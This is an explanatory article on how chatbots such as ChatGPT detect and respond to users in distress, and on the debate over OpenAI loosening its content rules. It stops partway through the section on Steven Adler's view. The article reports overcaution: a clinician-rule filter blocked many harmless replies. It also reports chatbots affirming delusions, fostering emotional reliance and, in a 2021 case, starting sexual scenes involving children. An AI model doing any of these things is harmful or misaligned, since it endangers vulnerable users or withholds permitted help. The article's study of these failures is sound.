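# Mental-health safeguards in general-purpose chatbots, and what happens to them when content rules are loosened

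## Chatbots, distress and the rules they follow

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that its developer offers for any task, from debugging code to talking over a bad week. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. The developer then trains the model further on conversations to play the part of the assistant. Nothing in this design limits the subject of conversation. Some companies build chatbots specifically for therapy or companionship, but someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet can also use it to write about a divorce or about wanting to die.

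Chatbots appeal to people in distress partly because they answer at any hour, however often someone returns to the same subject. They also feel private, and OpenAI has cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. After Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that she had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. One case cannot show how common such secrecy is, but it shows that a chatbot can receive a warning that nobody else gets, and that someone then has to decide what the software should do with it.

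Developers have answered with safeguards, meaning any trained behaviour, filter, alert or product feature intended to protect a user in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a recent one, which lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify in a crisis. Developers also set content rules, which govern the subjects a chatbot may discuss and the material it may produce, such as erotica, violence or self-harm. Since October 2025, OpenAI and its critics have been arguing over whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to loosen its content rules.

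### How many people are in distress

For some time, OpenAI did not know how often its users showed signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for those signs, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI published estimates for three conditions on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

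The first category is psychosis and mania. Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, often through delusions, which are false beliefs held against all evidence. The Australian Psychological Society, citing the health service Healthdirect, describes mania as bringing grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep. OpenAI began with these two because they are relatively common psychiatric emergencies and tend to be intense. It left out depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered depression's most acute form.

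OpenAI's second category covers suicide and self-harm. The third is emotional reliance, which means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Liking the chatbot or using it heavily does not qualify by itself.

OpenAI gave its results as shares of weekly users and of messages, so converting them to counts requires weekly totals. *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, from ABC7 News, noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month. For messages, Gizmodo used the company's figure of about 18 billion a week.

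| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The two suicide figures use different criteria. OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it also counted messages that contained implicit signs or suicidal thoughts without a plan. Adding up the rows would count some users more than once, because they show signs of more than one condition. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, to just under 3 million, if they do not overlap at all. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot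 mental health crisis* referred to "millions" of people whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. At 800 million users, that is correct only if no more than about 400,000 people belong to both groups.

OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare" and warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimates are uncertain mainly because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI finds them with automated detection, and any detector trades precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, against recall, the share of real cases that it flags. In a hypothetical example, a fairly accurate detector examines a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. It flags 630 of them, a recall of 90%, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people. The apparent prevalence is then 0.16%, and fewer than four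 in ten of the flagged users are real cases. If the false alarms rose to two in a thousand, the apparent prevalence would rise to 0.26% even though nobody's health had changed.

OpenAI explained this trade-off in a footnote but did not give its detectors' precision or recall alongside the estimates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the estimates are too high or too low. They could be too high if the detectors mistake a novelist's draft for a confession, or too low if people in serious danger never say so. OpenAI correctly points out that mental distress exists in every society and will turn up in any product with enough users, but the estimates do not show whether the chatbot makes it better or worse.

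OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new figures for the share of users in each group. If the old shares still held, the counts would rise to 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups. That assumption is highly uncertain, since OpenAI had cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first. The figures on teenagers that it released in October 2026 concern time spent on ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Time spent is a poor measure of distress, because a suicidal message takes seconds to type.

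### Three kinds of rule

People who argue about "restrictions" on chatbots often mean different things. Some rules set out which content is allowed. Others shape the chatbot's personality, including its warmth, its humour and how readily it agrees. Others cover what it must do when a user seems to be at risk. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, contains all three kinds and protects them to different degrees.

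The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and OpenAI can change one only by rewriting the document or its detailed policies. OpenAI can vary a "system" rule between products or groups of users, for instance by age, but users and outside developers cannot override it. The developer and user levels come next, followed by "guidelines", which even a hint from the user can override.

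The ban on erotica is a system rule, so OpenAI could permit erotica for adults without changing any root rule. The ban has exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. According to a note beside it, many users had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024.

Tone and style are set at the guideline level, so a user who asks the chatbot to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such defaults as the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't specified it. Since many people never specify it, OpenAI can change the experience of many users at once by changing the default personality.

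The main rules for users at risk are root rules. The model must not encourage self-harm or affirm delusions, and it must respond to an indirect hint of suicide as seriously as to an open statement. It may not form any relationship that undermines the user's wish for human company. One of OpenAI's examples shows how different these rules are from rules on content. A user writes that he feels incredible after two nights without sleep, is close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Flight prices are harmless, but the model should hold off, suggest rest, and encourage him to talk to a professional or someone he trusts, because his message contains prominent signs of mania.

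OpenAI gives root protection to only some of its rules on mental health. It put its guidance on ordinary conversations about the subject, such as acknowledging feelings and avoiding diagnoses, at the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

An invented conversation illustrates the separation between content rules and mental-health safeguards. Martin, an adult, is writing a love story with a chatbot late at night and asks for the bedroom scene in full detail. In its usual courteous tone, the chatbot skips the scene and continues the story from the couple's next morning. Martin then types that he has spoken to nobody else since his wife left, and that once the story is finished he will have no reason to stick around. The chatbot pauses the story, asks whether he is thinking about suicide, gives him the number of a crisis line and asks who could be with him that night.

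If OpenAI or any other developer changes only the content rule, the chatbot writes the love scene in full, as courteously as before, and still stops to respond to Martin's remark in the same way. If the developer changes only the personality, the chatbot calls him "my friend", makes jokes and uses a lot of emoji, but it still keeps the love scene discreet and asks about suicide, perhaps in warmer words. If the developer changes only the rule for users at risk, the love scene stays discreet and the tone courteous, but the chatbot treats Martin's remark as a plot idea and suggests a melancholy last chapter. This is the change that could lead to his death, even though the reply contains no erotica or rudeness.

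So the rules can vary independently on paper, but they sometimes overlap. Suppose the friendlier chatbot told Martin that it understood him as his wife never had. Someone writing personality settings might consider that warm, but OpenAI's text treats a very similar reply, which claims a "unique and powerful" bond with the user, as a breach of the root rule on real-world ties. Personality can vary only within that rule, and a chatbot that aims to please will often come close to breaking it.

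OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that training sometimes teaches them things the company did not intend. It adds that safety boundaries and personality often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. But the same model may have to learn both, and a developer who edits one paragraph of a document like the Model Spec cannot be sure that only one behaviour will change.

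### Altman's announcement

On 14 October 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released its estimates, Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" now that it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

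Most of the attention went to erotica for verified adults, which Altman promised for December and OpenAI shelved in March 2026. Grok already offered companions for sexual role-play, and Axios described it as the most permissive of the large chatbots. But Altman's post also said that within weeks users would get a version that behaved more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. It could sound very human, use plenty of emoji or "act like a friend" if the user wanted.

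For a user at risk of emotional reliance, the promise of a chatbot that acts like a friend may matter more than the promise of erotica. OpenAI's own results give some support for this. Altman had proposed making ChatGPT's personality more like GPT-4o's. In tests OpenAI published later that month, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers on emotional reliance from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The comparison does not show that GPT-4o's warmth caused its worse answers, since the two models differ in many other ways.

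Critics, including the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, responded quickly. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the treatment of R-rated films, which adults can choose to watch but children cannot, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, he also narrowed the original claim, saying that the new freedoms would not apply to everyone, that ChatGPT would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others, and that the company did not plan to loosen its mental health policies.

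The two statements are consistent if the "restrictions" in the first were limits on content and personality that OpenAI had adopted as a precaution, and the "policies" in the second were its rules for users at risk. Altman did not say which restrictions he meant, but OpenAI's next step fits that reading. On 27 October, within a fortnight of announcing that it would loosen restrictions, the company revised the Model Spec to include fuller and firmer rules on delusions, mania, real-world relationships and indirect signs of suicide risk.

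Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, asked whether OpenAI could keep ChatGPT safe once it allowed erotica, at a time of growing concern over "AI psychosis". This is a press term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during chatbot use. Because the announcement also covered personality, the broader question is whether a developer can loosen the limits on what a chatbot may write, or on how much it sounds like a friend, without weakening what it does for someone like Martin.

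## How providers detect and respond to distress

If Martin were using ChatGPT, a simple keyword search would miss his remark about having no reason to stick around, because the remark never mentions suicide. OpenAI relies on several safeguards. Some shape the reply or check it before Martin sees it, and others bring in another person. The harm from a false alarm depends on the safeguard. An unneeded helpline number wastes a few seconds of Martin's time, while an unneeded message to his sister could frighten her and embarrass him.

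### Inside the conversation

ChatGPT uses software called a router to choose which model answers a user. The router can pick a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model, which works through the context before replying. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The company's tests had shown that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. By late October 2025, OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. Users who chose a model for its warmth may therefore get replies from a different one.

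Earlier conversations might also help ChatGPT interpret his remark. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If Martin had said a week earlier that he was giving away his belongings, such a note could make tonight's remark clearer. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. When they were introduced, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, not mania developing over several weeks.

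Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to reply in supportive language and to steer the user towards help. With GPT-5, it added a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general answer where a detailed one could be dangerous. If Martin asked for a last chapter in which the hero takes his own life, the model could write about the grief of those left behind, leave out how the hero died, and ask Martin about himself. A model trained the older way might have refused the whole request, which can end a conversation when the person most needs a reply.

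After the model produces an answer, separate models called classifiers check and label the text. ChatGPT automatically blocks answers that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training. The protections are stronger for minors and logged-out users, and ChatGPT blocks images of self-harm for everyone. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had failed to block some material it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

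If a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere. It also suggests a break during very long sessions. Because this reminder depends on session length, it can reach a distressed user whom every other safeguard has missed, but it will also interrupt many people who are not in distress.

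Developers use several layers so that one can catch another's mistakes. If three safeguards each missed one case in ten, independently of the others, only one case in a thousand would get past all three. In practice their misses are probably related, because the router, the model and the classifier all work from the same conversation, and all three could miss a remark as indirect as Martin's.

### Telling another person

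Up to this point, nobody but Martin knows what he has written. Trusted Contact, the feature that OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, can change that if he has set it up beforehand. The announcement and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the following steps:

1. Martin opens his settings and names one adult, such as his sister. He must give her email address, and OpenAI recommends adding her phone number.
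2. His sister receives an invitation that explains the role. She has a week to accept, and she does not need a ChatGPT account. If she declines or does not answer, Martin can name someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations in which Martin may be talking about suicide in a way that signals a serious safety concern. If they flag one for review, ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister. It encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to begin.
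4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends his sister a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The notice gives Martin's name and a general reason, that he discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern. It includes a request that his sister contact him, links to advice, and a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. It omits everything he wrote, and OpenAI's sample gives the time only as "recently". This protects Martin's privacy, but his sister cannot tell whether he made one ambiguous remark or described a plan, or whether it happened ten minutes or several hours ago.

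OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. A contact who cannot reach the user can try someone else who might check on them, and should call emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. OpenAI adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. The company does not present the trusted contact feature as an emergency service, so any decision to send help would fall to the contact.

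Trusted Contact protects only people who have turned it on, and many users may not know that it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company also said that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

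Suicide-prevention specialists who spoke to NPR saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a non-profit, said people in her organisation's focus groups had asked for a contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins wanted OpenAI to offer it to all users before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Sophie Rottenberg might have been one of these people.

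Teenagers have a separate system that does not require them to choose a contact. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, alerts are on by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, specially trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. OpenAI also notifies the parent if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. It is gradually adding alerts for cases in which ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over possible harm to others. Parents never receive the conversation itself. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, which stops the alerts, but the parent is notified if the teenager does so.

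Outside testing raises doubts about how reliably these alerts arrive. For its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers then held conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour, all with explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. In separate testing over several weeks, the organisation received four alerts. One came three hours after the first disclosure serious enough to count as a crisis, and another came three days after it. The other two came within an hour of testing on the subject.

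Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. OpenAI replied that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer, so the delay cannot explain all the missing alerts. The evidence for Common Sense Media's explanation is also limited, because the new accounts were on the free plan while the long-running tests used paid accounts, and four alerts are too few to separate the effects of account history, plan type and chance. Still, parents have good reason not to count on an alert after a first explicit disclosure.

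### Why most alarms are false

False alarms make OpenAI's prevalence estimates uncertain, and they also limit how sensitive its safeguards can be. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12% of the people it flags would be at risk, even though it would classify about 99% of all users correctly.

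If *p* is the share of users at risk, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision, the share of flags that are correct, equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, precision depends heavily on *f*. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

Most classifiers score each conversation, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. The recall and false-alarm rates below are assumptions, but any detector that makes mistakes will show the same pattern.

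| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Other users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds another 105 people at risk but wrongly flags almost 40,000 more, or about 380 for each extra person found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a helpline number to 380 people who don't need it may be acceptable if it reaches one suicidal person, but frightening 380 families by messaging relatives is much harder to justify. Developers therefore have good reason to use a low threshold for helplines and routing, and a high one followed by human review for alerts.

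The number of reviewers also limits the choice. At 800 million weekly users, the medium threshold would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. The high threshold would still require about 3,400. A "small team" can cope only if it sees far fewer cases, either because the threshold is higher still or because it receives conversations only from users who have set up an alert. OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact suggests the second explanation for adults, since under that feature a conversation goes to human review only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact.

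In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said that for teenagers it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent. The missing alerts in Common Sense Media's test are hard to reconcile with that preference. One possible explanation is that OpenAI set a high threshold to keep the number of reviews manageable, but it has not published the threshold.

### When OpenAI calls the police

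OpenAI has treated threats to other people differently from threats to oneself. In August 2025, the company said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm others, and that the reviewers could ban accounts and refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

The provider cites privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases, but privacy alone cannot explain the difference, because people type threats against others in the same private window. A better justification is that the intended victim of an attack has not agreed to the risk and has no way of knowing about it, while a suicidal user is already talking to the chatbot and may stop if the police could turn up at the door. False alarms strengthen this argument, because with the medium threshold above and no human review, almost nine in ten visits would go to people who were not at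 risk.

There is also a serious argument for reporting users at risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* noted that a human therapist would have had to report that Rottenberg was a danger to herself, which suggests that confidentiality can give way when someone's life is in immediate danger. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions before deciding, so the comparison does not show that software should report everyone it flags. A trained reviewer who has read the conversation is better placed than a classifier to decide whether to report.

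OpenAI soon considered an exception for minors. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that in September 2025 Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities when a young person was at risk and the company could not reach the parents, but said the change was not final. Later that month, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services in such cases. Its current guidance for parents tells them to call emergency services themselves if a child is in immediate danger, and does not describe a procedure for OpenAI to do so.

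For adults, OpenAI has not announced a reversal of its August 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police. Its statement *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, said that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI applies this standard flexibly, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. For users at risk of self-harm, the statement mentions crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and directions to seek emergency help, but not police referral. It does not repeat the August 2025 policy either, so it is uncertain whether that policy still applies in full.

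### How OpenAI trains the behaviour

Developers have to decide what counts as a good reply to a user in distress before they can train a model to give one. In October 2025, OpenAI described its method as a five-step cycle. The company maps the ways a conversation could cause harm, measures how often they occur, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model or the product, and measures again.

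OpenAI centres this process on detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of sensitive conversations and set out ideal and undesired replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating or analysing the models' output. OpenAI then trained the model further, a stage called post-training, to make the preferred kind of reply more likely.

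OpenAI has published examples of the kind of replies it is aiming for. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The chatbot takes his fear seriously but states clearly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It then offers calming exercises and suggests that he talk to a professional or a friend. In another, a user prefers talking to AI to talking to people. The chatbot thanks the user, explains that it should add to human company and not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. Both replies depend on accepting how someone feels without necessarily agreeing with what they believe, which a model trained mainly to please would find difficult.

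OpenAI measures how well its safeguards work in real conversations and in tests filled with hard cases. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. By February 2026, it was also using longer simulated conversations, because its safeguards had proved less reliable as conversations went on.

OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to judge it. If a taxonomy is wrong about what helps a person with delusions, the model could learn the mistake and score well for it. More testing of the same kind would not remove this weakness.

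Clinicians also disagree. When several rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so on that assumption the experts were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. OpenAI reasonably calls this level of agreement "fair". For a substantial share of difficult replies, professionals have no settled answer for the model to learn, so the company has to choose one.

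### Turning clinical judgment into rules

If experts disagree, it helps to know exactly whose judgment a safeguard applies and why it blocked a particular reply. Neither is easy to see in a trained model. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter in which clinicians had the final say over the rules. The clinicians were two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, and they settled on four:

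- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource. Conversations about disordered eating do not count as self-harm for this purpose.
- If the person's condition is of at least moderate severity, the reply must refer them to a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
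- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or supply a numerical target. It may always validate the emotion.

The filter breaks each exchange into sixteen facts, such as whether the user shows signs of crisis and whether the reply contains a referral. A language model supplies fifteen of them, and an exact text search for the US emergency numbers 988 and 911 supplies the other. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to these facts, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. The filter passes the reply, adds a referral to it, or replaces it with a standard message. The researchers used a logic-checking program to prove that the rules had seven intended properties, and tested all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. If the filter replaces a reply, a developer can see which rule and which facts were responsible.

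Lyu and colleagues compared this with a more common method, in which a language model reads the rules and judges the reply directly. They used Llama-3.3-70B for both. The two methods reached the same final outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The direct method called for adding a crisis number to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the number was there, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. The model could evidently detect the number but did not apply that information when judging the whole reply at once.

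The rule-based filter avoided that error but made others. It raised false alarms on 48% of the 81 messages that the clinicians had marked as needing no crisis resource, compared with 28% for the judging model. Each method missed two of the 13 messages that did need a crisis resource. The filter also blocked replies in 22 of 50 plainly harmless conversations, while the judging model did so in four.

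Much of this overcaution arose because the filter assumed the more dangerous possibility whenever the language model could not determine a fact. The researchers tested the effect on 500 borderline health questions that they had not used to develop the rules. The filter blocked 80 of the replies, added a referral to 364, and left 56 unchanged. Treating unknown facts as absent would have cut the blocked replies to 24, while sending every uncertain case to a human would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The clinicians kept the cautious setting after seeing these results.

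The study also measured the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms on real annotations. After the researchers revised the rules and the questions they asked the model, the filter correctly cleared 60.5% of the messages without a crisis, up from 27.6%, but it caught 83.3% of the messages with one, down from 94.4%.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the filter is not ready for users. It examines one message and one reply at a time, so it could not detect a danger that emerged over an evening, and a logical proof offers no protection when the language model gets the facts wrong. Two trainees also cannot represent clinical opinion as a whole. The more useful result is that clinicians could change a rule, see its effect and decide whether to accept the drawbacks, which is difficult when the rule exists only as a tendency in a trained model.

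### Other companies' chatbots

Other developers use some of the same safeguards. Anthropic has a self-harm classifier in Claude and works with a helpline partner. Education Week (2025) quoted a Meta spokesperson saying the company trains its AIs to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to connect them with expert resources. Axios noted that Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, about six months before OpenAI. Character.AI's chatbots play characters, and the company has been blamed for more than one teenager's suicide. None of this shows where the companies set their thresholds, whether a person reviews the flags, or what happens to someone who ignores the helpline number.

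Outside tests allow a more direct comparison. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a mental-health laboratory at Stanford Medicine on a risk assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, published in November. It found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but all four consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to other conditions that affect young people. Meta objected that the tests predated important updates. The assessment did not name Grok among the platforms it criticised, so it offers no comparison with xAI's safeguards.

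The shared weakness is consistent with how these systems developed, at least at OpenAI, which concentrated on acute self-harm before turning to mania, delusions and emotional reliance. An explicit statement about suicide is comparatively easy for a classifier to recognise and has an obvious response. Illness is much harder to detect when its only signs are sleeplessness, grand plans or gradual withdrawal from friends.

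Some mental-health apps built for teenagers respond to distress faster than ChatGPT does. When Common Sense Media tested such apps, explicit disclosures like those in its ChatGPT test led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users, and their developers expect those users to be in distress, so a larger share of their alarms should be correct. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has to identify teenagers in distress among hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with something else.

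## Three views on loosening content rules

Those who argued over Altman's announcement agree that users in crisis need protection, and none of the three main positions depends on erotica being wrong in itself. Altman and OpenAI argue that the company now has better safeguards, so adults should be free to choose for themselves. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wants the company to prove that the safeguards work before it loosens any rules. Other researchers, campaigners and litigants think that the subject of a conversation matters less than how developers design the chatbot to behave.

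### Letting adults choose

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published a month before his announcement, Altman (2025) set out the principle that people should be able to use OpenAI's tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". For example, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. He called fiction about suicide a much harder case, but decided that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write it. It should do neither for teenagers, he wrote, because OpenAI puts their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

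Together with his posts that October, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. Only a small share of users are at risk from what a chatbot writes.
2. The rules that OpenAI adopted for their sake apply to everyone, and make ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for the rest.
3. OpenAI can now recognise many of the users at risk and protect them directly.
4. Other adults are entitled to decide what they read and write, provided they do not harm anyone else.
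5. OpenAI should therefore relax the general rules for adults and rely on targeted safeguards for people at risk.

Altman had defended the first step in August 2025, after users protested at the withdrawal of GPT-4o. In a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that most people could tell fiction and role-play from reality, but "a small percentage cannot". He did not want the AI to reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He also told Platformer that only a very small percentage of users were in parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided attachments like those fans form with celebrities.

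OpenAI's later estimates show why the number of users at risk matters to the second step. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, a rule that applies to everyone restricts about 665 other people for each person in that group. This ratio is somewhat too high, since different people may be in danger in different weeks, but even a group ten times as large would be only 1.5% of users.

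Altman's argument depends mostly on the third step. Without it, he would be asking vulnerable people to bear more risk so that others could enjoy the product more. His announcement referred to "new tools" without listing them. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took this to mean that OpenAI had overdone its earlier restrictions and could now tell which users were prone to psychosis. Altman did not claim that much, and The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) pointed out that his follow-up did not explain how the company would identify users in crisis. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better. The company also told Nolan that it was building age-prediction software to estimate whether a user is under 18, and that ChatGPT would apply its under-18 settings whenever the estimate was uncertain.

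The argument can hold even if targeted safeguards make mistakes, as long as they protect people at risk about as well as the general rules did. A ban on erotica would not help Martin when he says that he will have no reason to stick around. If the ban protects few people like him, lifting it reduces safety only slightly, and improving the chatbot's response to his remark matters more than keeping sex scenes discreet.

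Altman's "moral police" reply supports the fourth step, which concerns authority as well as harm. Even if a company could guess which lawful stories are good for people, nobody gave it the authority to enforce that guess on hundreds of millions of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, quotes Altman as calling users' freedom "an important part of our mission". His comparison with R-rated films gave a precedent for leaving such choices to adults.

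In the same post, Altman promised to help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Those aims can conflict when, for example, a man who wants to rebuild his friendships also wants to spend tonight with a chatbot that acts like his girlfriend. OpenAI then has to decide which wish to serve. Altman's principle favours giving him the chatbot unless he is in crisis, while the Model Spec's rule against undermining users' wish for human company favours helping him rebuild his friendships.

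Some users wanted more choice over personality too. Nolan reports that nearly six thousand people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, calling it "unique and irreplaceable". After OpenAI restored the model, members of the campaign complained that the company was routing them to GPT-5 without their consent. They see a safeguard that changes the model mid-conversation as a restriction. They take Altman's argument further than he did, since he proposed relaxing the general rules but keeping the special treatment of users in distress.

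### Proof before permission

Adler answered Altman in the New York Times in late October 2025 with an essay called *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'*. According to the condensed version in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, his team discovered in spring 2021 that a customer's text-based role-playing game that used OpenAI's technology kept turning into sexual fantasy. Some scenes involved children or violent abductions. Players started some of them, and the AI started others. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate about user freedom, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models.

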